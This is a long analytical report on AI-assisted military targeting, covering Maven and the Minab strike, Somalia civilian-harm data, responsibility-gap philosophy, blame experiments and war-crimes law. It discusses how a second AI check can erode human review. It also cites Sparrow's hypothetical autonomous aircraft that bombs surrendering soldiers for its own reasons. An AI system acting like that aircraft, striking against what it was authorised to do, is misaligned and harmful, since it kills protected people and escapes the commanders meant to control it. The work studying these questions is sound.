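The re-checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab raise the question of how human control changes when another program reviews a target before a person does. An invented example shows that safety can improve while human control declines. Suppose again that software makes 50 wrong recommendations and that reviewers working alone catch 40% of them. The army then adds a second AI, which removes some of the errors before the reviewers see them.

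| Hypothetical case | Wrong targets that reach reviewers | Share reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second AI | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| Second AI with separate data, reviewers stay careful | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Second AI with separate data, reviewers relax | 20 | 10% | 18 |
| Second AI with the same outdated data, reviewers relax | 45 | 10% | About 40 |

If the second AI uses separate data, it reduces the number of wrong strikes even if the reviewers become less careful. But the reviewers now catch two errors instead of 20, so the AI does most of the checking. If the second AI uses the same outdated data as the first, the army makes more wrong strikes and uses less human judgement.

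The programming experiment gives some reason to expect reviewers to relax once code passes automatic checks. Participants readily noticed faulty code when the checks failed it, but missed most of the defects in code that passed. The experiment had no group without automatic checks, though, so it can't show that a pass made people less careful.

A second AI adds to human control if it gives the officer something she can judge, such as a recent photograph that contradicts the database, and leaves the decision to her. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a machine detects morally sensitive situations and hands them to a person. The second AI replaces her control if its approval of a target counts as verification, or if it discards targets under rules that no officer examines. An army could find out which is happening by testing the same reviewers with and without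 the second AI, using planted errors that the AI is known to miss.

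## Does AI-assisted targeting harm fewer civilians?

The public evidence does not show whether AI-assisted targeting harms fewer civilians. Supporters and critics disagree about whether the software would prevent mistakes or multiply them. A comparison of US strikes in Somalia before and after the introduction of Maven found more civilian deaths afterwards. But the US had also loosened its rules for strikes, and it does not disclose which strikes used AI.

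### The humanitarian case

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots could one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it has not clearly identified a target. It feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It need not distort new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the Vincennes seem to have done. It could also combine data from many sensors faster than a person. A robot working beside soldiers could report crimes they commit, which might deter some of those crimes.

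Arkin thinks soldiers set a low standard for machines to meet, though he doesn't expect machines to be perfect. He cites a 2006 survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

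This evidence applies better to robots on patrol than to targeting software. The troops in the survey met civilians face to face, often in heavy combat. An officer approving targets at a distant headquarters is less likely to be enraged or afraid for her life, and more likely to make the kind of mistake reported at Minab, where staff believed something false about a building.

Arkin also attaches conditions to the use of autonomous weapons, and lists telling fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. *Counterpoint* (2015) would confine the weapons to specialised tasks, such as countering snipers, and to intense wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians than in a counterinsurgency. He wanted a moratorium until researchers knew whether the humanitarian benefit was achievable, and would accept a ban if it was not. His threshold for accepting the technology, given in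 *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, is that it causes fewer noncombatant casualties than soldiers do.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski, 2022) makes a case that fits decision-support systems more closely. It was written at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, and draws on about 2,000 incidents from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia, Yemen and elsewhere. In about half the incidents, troops had mistaken civilians for fighters and targeted them, whereas US forces in Afghanistan had assumed that civilians died because they were near a genuine target. A more precise missile does not help when troops have chosen the wrong target.

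Misidentification takes two forms. Troops may misread someone's appearance or behaviour, or they may attach correct information to the wrong person, for instance when a drone crew following a fighter's car switches to another car without noticing. Lewis and Ilachinski suggest starting with four uses of AI:

- alerting the crew when someone enters the target area shortly before a strike;
- comparing the latest images with those that staff used to estimate civilian harm;
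- warning that a tracked vehicle may no longer be the same one;
- recognising protective symbols such as the red cross, which Australian forces have already tried in field experiments.

They apply these ideas to a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker whom the military had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Analysts had treated his visits to suspicious places as evidence against him, but had no matching process for noticing visits to innocent ones, such as his aid organisation's office. Software that mapped civilian routines might have supplied that context, and an alert about people near the car might have prompted a pause.

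In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, Kraus (2026) reports a stronger claim. A member of the Maven team wrote that the ten would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This is hard to believe because the software only detects objects. It would have found a car and a driver, but the fatal error was misidentifying the driver.

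If AI can prevent civilian deaths, refusing to use it may also be wrong. Margulies (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*, cites an argument that the legal duty to take constant care of civilians includes trying to use AI that gives planners better information.

### More targets and less time

Software that detects what people miss can also put civilians in danger. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack during the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. The Maven software detected a vehicle that human observers had overlooked, and the ground commander called in the attack, which killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat. He said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim and never released the results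 of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle and people then misjudged who was in it.

AI also produces more targets. Kraus reports that a US Army corps helping Ukraine used Maven to pass along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." After US strikes in Iraq in February 2024, a Central Command official said her colleagues had been using computer vision and had "certainly had more opportunities to target", according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*.

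Each target gets less attention when the number of targets grows faster than the staff. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend "tactical patience", which means taking extra time to check when the situation allows. In one of their examples, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected a bomb. The crew didn't have to fire at once, so they moved to another angle and saw that the two were children. An army that saves time with software can use it for checks like this one or for more strikes. Commanders make that choice, so the same software could save civilians in one campaign and endanger them in another.

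The software also makes its own mistakes. One Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence, according to Air Force Times. The general who disclosed this said the system had been trained on the wrong data. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that militaries link several AI systems together, so one system's errors feed into the next.

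### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, Maven reached Baledogle Airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were stationed. The official who led Maven's integration called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than America's more prominent wars, according to *Maven's dawn* (2026), the version of Shabibi's article that Airwars published. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years on either side of Maven's arrival.

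| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for about 19.

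**Chance.** The higher rate of harm per strike could be an accident of small numbers. One in seven is about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes, and slightly more than one in five is about 32 of the 153 later ones. That gives 14.1% and 20.9%. A standard test divides the difference by the error one would expect if the true risk had stayed the same:

z = (0.209 − 0.141) ÷ √(0.189 × 0.811 × (1/64 + 1/153)) ≈ 1.2

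Here 0.189 is the share of harmful strikes in both periods together, and 0.811 is the remainder. Researchers usually want a z of about 2 before they rule out chance. If the risk had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would still turn up about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so the risk per strike may have dropped slightly. A study would need roughly 460 strikes in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 14% to 21%.

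Chance cannot explain the jump from 64 strikes to 153, which reflects decisions that people made.

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration loosened the rules for strikes in part of Somalia by designating it an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Shabibi's article, lists two further changes: officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more extensively. Each change could have increased both strikes and civilian harm without any AI.

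The new rules also took effect during the "before" period, so that period combines about fifteen months of strict rules with about nine months of loose ones. Comparing only those nine months with the period after Maven arrived would be fairer, because the rules in the two periods were more alike. But the nine months contain at most 64 strikes, so chance could affect the result even more.

Some of the strikes after Maven arrived probably involved no AI. Kraus writes that special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, but later found that it sometimes helped them spot people and vehicles, though more than half of its detections were wrong. If many strikes in the second period did not use Maven, the comparison would understate its effect, whether good or bad. Even a clear result would apply to models from 2017 to 2019, which are a poor guide to the software in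 use now.

**Counting.** According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A change of researchers partway through the second period may have affected how many reports of harm were found. The comparison also seems to include weaker allegations. Its minimum counts add up to 104 deaths in four years, while Airwars' minimum estimate for the whole campaign since 2007 is lower, at 91, because it covers only incidents that US forces confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair.

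Official figures can be much lower than the number of civilian casualties alleged. In early 2020 US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, according to The Intercept (2020). Yet the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, alleging that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded.

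Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. He also finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm. That is fair, but the comparison could easily have missed a modest reduction, since the looser rules would have increased harm. Palantir told him that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Testing that claim would require the same missing data on AI's role.

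### Harm per strike and total harm

Both sides can be right if they measure different things. If AI halved the harm per strike while the number of strikes tripled, total harm would rise by half. In Somalia, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58%, from 0.39 to 0.16, to keep the toll at 25 after strikes rose to 153.

Harm per strike is the better measure of how carefully a force carries out an attack it has already decided on. Lewis and Ilachinski recommend monitoring the share of strikes that harm civilians, but warn that this share also depends on the terrain, the enemy's tactics and the type of operation. A force can also lower the share without making anyone safer, for example by adding 100 strikes on remote, empty camps.

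People who live near the targets face the combined risk of all the strikes. Defenders of AI can reply that more strikes may end a war sooner, or replace ground assaults that would have killed more people. That may be true in some wars, but it has to be shown for each one. It would be difficult to show for Somalia, where the US has acknowledged 106 airstrikes so far in 2026, nine years after Maven arrived (DeCamp, 2026, *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia*).

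### A reduction achieved without AI

Lewis and Ilachinski document a reduction in civilian harm in Afghanistan, but it came from analysing data and issuing new orders. The international force there began tracking civilian harm in late 2008, originally to answer accusations. From 2009, CNA's analysts searched the records for patterns. They found, for example, that pilots had become more careful about bombing houses but still struck gatherings outdoors, so commanders issued clearer guidance. They also found that strikes begun in self-defence sometimes continued after the danger had passed.

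Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year and continued to fall. Harm per operation also fell where the analysts could measure it. When monthly monitoring showed several rates rising in January 2011, headquarters changed its operations and the rates fell again. This is a before-and-after comparison too, so other changes in the war may have contributed. The analysts who reported the success had also helped to design the measures. Still, the changes addressed specific causes that the analysts had found in the records.

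Through tracking, analysts also found that a precaution in Afghanistan had led to more harm overall. Forces had stopped firing warning shots because a few had hurt civilians, but this took away one of the few ways troops could warn approaching drivers. An AI safeguard could backfire in a similar way.

### Which strikes used AI?

To make a sound comparison, researchers would first need to know which strikes used AI and at which steps of the targeting cycle. Knowing only whether a strike used AI would be of little use for the war in Iran, because Maven supported almost all US strikes there, according to Hudson, so there are almost no others to compare them with.

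Researchers would also need to know the circumstances of each strike, including the type of target, the surroundings, the rules in force and the time available. If officers used AI mainly for difficult targets in cities, AI-assisted strikes could harm more civilians than other strikes even if the software reduced the harm each time. Investigators would also have to examine outcomes equally thoroughly for strikes with and without AI.

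Some of this information exists in secret files. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* describes the military's investigation of the April 2018 strike. Investigators blamed faulty intelligence and rushed, imprecise targeting by a team whose members considered themselves inexperienced, but concluded that the strike complied with the rules of engagement. A few hundred such files, each with a note of what the software contributed, would be far more informative than two totals.

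The Pentagon keeps such records from the public. Kraus reports that Maven has been exempt from freedom of information requests since soon after the controversy over Google's involvement, and *Maven's dawn* adds that the number of strikes it has assisted is classified. The need to hide current methods from an enemy hardly justifies withholding a yes-or-no record of which strikes in 2018 used software the military has long since replaced.

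The military may not always know whether it used AI in a strike. According to Airwars, a US official's remarks about the February 2024 strikes in Iraq were the first public US statement that particular strikes had used Maven. The Pentagon later admitted that the strikes had killed a civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. But Central Command said it "did not know" whether AI had been used, according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). If so, opening the files would not be enough, and the military would first have to start recording when it uses AI.

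Information about the victims is also incomplete. The US military has not accounted for dozens of people harmed in 2025, according to *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026). Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm that year, DeCamp reports. Even if the Pentagon now named every strike in Somalia that used AI, researchers would have no current official figures on who was killed.

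## Who is morally responsible when an AI-assisted strike goes wrong?

When an AI-assisted strike kills the wrong people, several people are usually morally responsible. One chose the software, another maintained its data, and others set the pace or approved the target. However, some philosophers argue that as weapons become more autonomous, they will cause wrongs for which nobody deserves blame. Critics have objected to every step of that argument, but the hardest case for them is when everybody took reasonable care and the machine still attacked people it should have spared.

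### The argument for a responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias uses the term for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what it will do, so a user who follows the manual has control and accepts responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. This division doesn't work for machines that learn in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

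The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), applied the idea to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft does not malfunction. It identifies the soldiers correctly and bombs them for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. Put together, the two papers give this argument:

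1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The programmers of a highly autonomous weapon can neither control nor predict its choices.
3. The commander who launches the weapon does not control its choices either.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So such a weapon can kill unjustly without anyone being responsible.
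6. A war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow gives two reasons for step 2. Makers who admit that a weapon may attack the wrong targets pass the responsibility to the army that uses it anyway. And a machine that learns may depart from what its makers intended, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. On step 3, he agrees that commanders are responsible when an artillery shell lands off target, but he thinks this reasoning does not extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make decisions that their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be responsible for them.

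Sparrow bases step 6 on respect. He writes that an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

He limits the argument to kinds of weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, so one freak accident does not make a weapon unethical. He also excludes weapons that existed in 2007, which he compares to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

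### Can commanders answer for a machine's choice?

Programmers have more control than step 2 suggests. They and their customers decide whether a weapon goes on learning after delivery, and an army can insist on a fixed version that it has tested. But fixed software can still be unpredictable. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, note that some writers trace the responsibility gap to the opacity or complexity of software, whether or not it learns. Even then, someone chose to release the software, and Matthias accepts that a maker may be responsible for selling an unpredictable lift without proper warnings.

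Few people reject step 4. Kneer and Christen mention a proposal to treat some AI systems as responsible agents, as we do corporations. Unlike a drone, though, a company has money for compensation and managers who can apologise. Sparrow argues that if machines could suffer in a way that made punishment meaningful, losing them in battle would be as serious as losing soldiers.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich disputes step 3. Suppose a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who are surrendering. On Himmelreich's definition, commanders control an outcome if it would occur in all similar situations where they gave the order, and would not occur if they gave none. This commander controls whether there is any risk of a bombing, but not whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, since in a similar situation it might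 have bombed someone else or nobody. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer is obviously responsible, despite having no control over which captive dies.

Unlike a killer, the commander may have good intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to answer for that decision even if it was the right one, which means giving reasons and perhaps apologising. Blame requires something more, such as recklessness.

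*The Start Button Problem* (2025) makes the same reply more briefly, arguing that the commander chose to activate the weapon and that anyone who activates an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make errors.

This general kind of foresight is stronger higher up the chain of command. Suppose tests show that a weapon attacks the wrong people on one mission in 1,000. An officer who launches it once can reasonably expect no such attack. A headquarters that orders 2,000 missions should expect about two, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Its generals could hardly claim that such an attack surprised them, even though they could not have known who would die.

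Sparrow's defenders can accept this and still object that answering for a risk is different from being to blame for a massacre. If the risk was reasonable, the commander owes the relatives an explanation, but killing men with their hands up still looks like a crime for which no one is to blame. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, an article on a technology-ethics website, calls this a "normative distance" between what the weapon did and what the officer authorised. The distance seems greater if the weapon recognises the surrender and attacks anyway. Himmelreich thinks commanders can foresee that kind of failure too, though an officer whose tests covered only misidentification might disagree.

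Another reply is to close the gap by agreement. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a similar commitment as a moral gambit, in which people who develop or use an unpredictable weapon hope that nothing goes wrong but accept in advance that they will be responsible if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard consider this gambit permissible only for weapons that do not kill.

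The proposal has practical advantages. A general who has promised to answer for every failure has a reason to demand better tests, and the victims' relatives know whom to ask. It also eases Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, if the general was free to decline. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it, just as a father who offers to go to prison for his son has not committed the son's crime. The promise also means little unless someone can enforce it.

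*The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes further objections by the legal philosopher John Danaher to making commanders responsible for their machines. The blame might not fall where people think it belongs, and such responsibility is hard to impose on organisations that divide the work among many units. Strict rules might also discourage people from building useful robots, though this objection is weaker when the robots are weapons. *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* concludes that the theory is robust but has significant problems in practice.

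### Does someone have to be to blame?

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think Sparrow asks the wrong question, because a weapon is permissible if it distributes risk fairly. An army that sends robots instead of soldiers lowers the risk to its own side, but it must not shift that risk onto civilians. They therefore think a public authority should regulate how reliable such weapons have to be. If a weapon meets a strict enough standard and still fails, there may be nobody to blame, much as when a well-built bridge collapses in an extraordinary storm.

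The comparison with bridges has a weakness. People who cross a bridge benefit from it and can usually vote for those who set its safety standards, while civilians in a war zone have no say in the failure rate that a foreign army finds acceptable. The army would also have to measure that rate. Still, under Simpson and Müller's approach, people could identify the officials who chose the standard, and they could explain it.

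Peter Königs goes further and asks why a responsibility gap would be bad at all. He doubts both of the usual answers, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would violate the rules of just war. There is reason to doubt the first. If somebody was careless, that person is to blame, so a gap arises only when everybody took due care and there was no carelessness for blame to deter.

In practice, though, investigators may be unable to tell the two situations apart. A commander might prefer a machine for a dubious mission because carelessness would be harder to prove. Such a commander would deserve blame but might never receive it. Kneer and Christen cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating to a machine than by delegating to a person. Sparrow would reply, on just war grounds, that respect for the dead requires someone to answer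 for killing them, however careful everyone was. Königs and Sparrow disagree about what the living owe the dead, and neither has an argument that the other would have to accept.

Danaher first warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves it. They may then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law. He later argued that some responsibility gaps have value because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices, in which every option wrongs someone. Suppose two missiles are falling on two neighbourhoods and an officer has only one interceptor left. If software chooses which missile to stop, the officer doesn't have to live with having made that choice.

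But that case is unusual, because in most targeting decisions the attacker can wait or choose another target. An officer who expects to bear responsibility for a strike may also examine it more carefully before approving it. An army that values responsibility gaps because they protect its staff from guilt may lose some of that caution.

### Four gaps instead of one

Both sides have mostly discussed blame. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four gaps, as Kneer and Christen report:

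- In a **culpability gap**, nobody deserves blame for the harm. Matthias and Sparrow describe this gap.
- In a **moral accountability gap**, the people involved cannot explain what happened. An officer may be unable to say why the software ranked one building above another.
- In a **public accountability gap**, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. An army might understand its mistake perfectly and keep the report secret.
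- In an **active responsibility gap**, people who design or use a system are not aware of their duties beforehand, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. A programmer who thinks she is building a search tool may not know that it will be used to select targets.

The last three can exist even when someone clearly deserves blame, and they have more ordinary remedies, such as records, disclosure and training. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that AI can even improve accountability. Stress and faulty memory have always made it hard to tell how soldiers reach decisions, whereas software can record the information it used and the options it rejected.

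An audit trail is a reasonable response to the moral accountability gap, although a list of inputs may not explain why a neural network weighed them as it did. It does little for the public accountability gap if nobody outside the chain of command can read it. Citizens would be in the same position as they are with the Minab strike, whose review is unpublished.

### Decision support and the problem of many hands

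Sparrow thought that human approval would avoid his problem in the short to medium term, but that a version of it returns when people rely heavily on a machine's judgement. He asked whether we can still hold a pilot responsible for firing on an aircraft that software wrongly marked as hostile.

When a strike involving a decision-support system goes wrong, an older idea, the problem of many hands, often explains the case better than a responsibility gap does. Political theorists use the term when so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contribution seems large enough to carry the blame. Several of these people had some control and some foresight, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody had the necessary control and foresight.

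In a hypothetical case, a strike hit a clinic that had been an enemy warehouse until 18 months earlier. The head of the database was supposed to have every entry rechecked yearly but skipped the checks because staff were short. An analyst had seen ambulances outside and recorded them in a separate system. The developer knew his software could not read that system and mentioned this deep in the manual. The reviewer had three minutes to check the target, and her screen did not show the entry's age. Her commander had ordered 1,000 approvals a day and had heard warnings that this was too many.

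| Person | Control | Foresight | Responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Could have ordered the recheck | Knew that some entries would be wrong, but not which | Neglecting a known duty |
| Analyst | Could have reported the change more widely, but not stopped the strike | Knew the building's use had changed, but not that it was on a target list | Little, unless passing it on was part of her job |
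| Developer | Could have made the software show the entry's age | Could expect busy users to miss a warning in the manual | A poor design, shared with the army that accepted it |
| Reviewer | Could have refused the target | Had no sign that this entry was wrong | Little, if she used her three minutes well |
| Commander | Could have lowered the quota or stopped the strikes | Had heard that haste would cause mistakes | The pace, and probably the largest share |

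The analyst had the crucial knowledge but could not stop the strike, and the reviewer who could have stopped it was missing that knowledge. The commander and the data owner both took risks they knew about and could have reduced. We may overlook this and conclude that there is a responsibility gap if we look for one person with full control and full foresight, because nobody had both. Himmelreich's reply works well here because it does not require the commander or the data owner to have foreseen this particular strike.

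A skipped recheck and an excessive quota are serious faults, but neither seems as grave as the deaths of a ward full of patients, so some people will feel that part of the blame is still unassigned. The organisation might bear the rest, though philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can deserve blame beyond what its members deserve.

Suppose instead that everyone did their job well. The data owner had the entry rechecked, the analyst's note reached the reviewer, the developer tested the software thoroughly and the commander allowed plenty of time. The software then combines accurate records in a way nobody had seen before and presents the clinic as a headquarters, with convincing evidence. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* describes a similar case for autonomous weapons, in which everyone involved does what they reasonably can to foresee failures.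 The strike on the clinic would leave a true culpability gap, even though an officer approved it.

Such a case resembles an ordinary accident, and Sparrow accepts that some accidents leave nobody responsible. It would raise the problem he describes only if it were typical of the software. That could happen if armies came to value AI for finding targets or plans that no officer would have thought of, because reviewers would then have little basis for rejecting a bad suggestion. For the systems publicly described so far, poor data, haste and weak testing are more familiar explanations for strikes that go wrong, and people are responsible for all three.

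### Where people put the blame

Even if the commander deserves most of the blame, the reviewer may receive it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human operator nearest to an accident can likewise absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes this as placing excessive responsibility on the operator. S. Kate Devitt (2023), in a separate paper also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, applies the idea to soldiers and adds the "cooked apple" to the "bad apple". A cooked apple is a sane, well-meaning soldier who is blamed because the information around them was too complex to handle.

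Elish drew on case histories such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. These cases show that blame can fall this way, but not how often it does, because she chose well-known accidents. Experiments can compare how people judge the same event when a person fills a role and when a machine does.

Kneer and Christen based an experiment on Sparrow's example. They recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too fast or were not native speakers. Each participant read one of two versions of a story in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. The pilot was either an experienced man or an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the moral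 responsibility of the pilot and the general from 1 to 7.

Participants held the AI pilot less responsible than the human one. The difference was 0.89 standard deviations, so if the ratings followed a normal curve, a randomly chosen rating of the human would be higher than one of the AI about 74% of the time. The AI's average rating was still above the middle of the scale. Many participants were evidently willing to hold a machine morally responsible, although Sparrow had expected people to resist the idea.

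Participants held the general more responsible when he sent the AI. The difference was 0.65 standard deviations overall and similar in all three countries, from 0.58 in the United States to 0.73 in Germany. The average for the general and pilot together hardly changed, so some responsibility seems to have moved from the pilot to the general.

Kneer and Christen write that people "partly exculpate" humans higher up the chain of command when they work with an autonomous system. Their ratings do not support this if one compares the generals in the two stories. People rated the general who worked with an autonomous system as more responsible than the general who sent a human pilot, though less responsible than the pilot who dropped the bombs.

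We can learn little about crumple zones from this result, because the story has no junior officer at a screen to take the blame. EMEX2 also flew the aircraft and chose the victims, whereas a decision-support system only advises. *Intelligence brings responsibility*, which reports non-military research, suggests that people hold AI responsible even when it is just an assistant. If that is also true of targeting software, people could blame the program for some of what they should blame on those who bought it or fed it old data.

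Other experiments suggest that blame shifts between the parties. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with a total of 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party broke a norm, and did so about equally for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one party was associated with less for the other. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found that mentioning the developer slightly lowered the blame for both the human and the AI. The official account of a strike could therefore affect who gets blamed by mentioning or omitting the developer.

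In the first study in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 720 people recruited online read about a planned strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched or cancelled the strike. Participants blamed the human pilot far more for cancelling it than for launching it, but blamed the machines about equally for either decision. Perhaps people expect a pilot to carry out a mission that superiors have approved. If they judge targeting officers the same way, an officer who doubts the software risks more blame for refusing a strike than for approving it, at least when the danger to civilians is uncertain.

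All these judgements come from people reading brief stories, mostly online. Military investigators have rank, loyalty and careers to consider, and they know far more about each case.

### What evidence could settle

To learn how often a true responsibility gap occurs, investigators would need to examine many failed strikes and record whether anyone ignored a warning, skipped a check or set an unreasonable pace. If they nearly always found such a fault, the gap would be mainly a problem for future weapons. If they often found failures that no one could explain, even though the people involved had been careful, Sparrow's case would be much stronger. Disciplinary records could show whether armies punish reviewers for their superiors' decisions.

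Better experiments could also directly test the "moral crumple zone", the idea that operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) varied a system's autonomy in surveys of the US public and asked about drone operators' blame for civilian deaths. A further study could give the operator only three minutes and an undated record, then add a commander who had set a quota, and ask people whom they blame.

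Such studies could not show whom people ought to blame. *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility there is according to leading theories and how much there should be according to strong intuitions. Experiments can measure the intuitions, but philosophers still have to decide whether to revise the theories or distrust the intuitions. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, connect the disagreement to an older one about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment. Someone who thinks being responsible mainly means deserving those reactions will find a gap wherever nobody deserves them. But if it mainly means owing reasons and an apology, a commander who took a justified risk can be responsible enough to leave no gap.

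## Can the law hold anyone to account?

The law can hold a state responsible for an AI-assisted strike on the wrong target, but courts will rarely convict an officer who approved the strike in good faith. War crimes generally require proof of what a person intended or knew. It is hard to prove that any one person knew enough when the relevant information is spread across databases, software and staff. A state's responsibility depends less on what anyone intended or knew, but few courts can hear the claim. By early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a case whose outcome depended on AI-assisted targeting.

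### What did the officer know?

Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), requires a defendant to have acted with intent and knowledge unless another rule applies. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the court's judges have interpreted as virtual certainty. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the defendant lacked the required intent or knowledge. An officer who attacks a clinic, sincerely believing it is an enemy headquarters, therefore does not commit the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

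It is harder to judge an officer who has doubts. Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind:

| What the officer thinks | Legal term | Enough under Article 30? |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to hit the clinic. | Direct intent | Yes |
| She is practically certain that the building is a clinic. | Knowledge | Yes |
| She thinks it may be a clinic and accepts that outcome. | Dolus eventualis | No, on the ICC judges' reading |
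| She knows there is a serious risk that it is a clinic, but hopes it isn't. | Recklessness | No, on the same reading |
| She doesn't think of the risk, but should. | Negligence | No |

Other courts have accepted a lower standard of fault. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness was enough when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over attacks on civilians during the siege of Sarajevo.

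Lawyers disagree about Minab partly for this reason. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) says the mission based this finding on a reckless failure to verify the target and could have argued the case more convincingly. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's analysis, although its author has no doubt that both the United States and Iran committed war crimes during the conflict.

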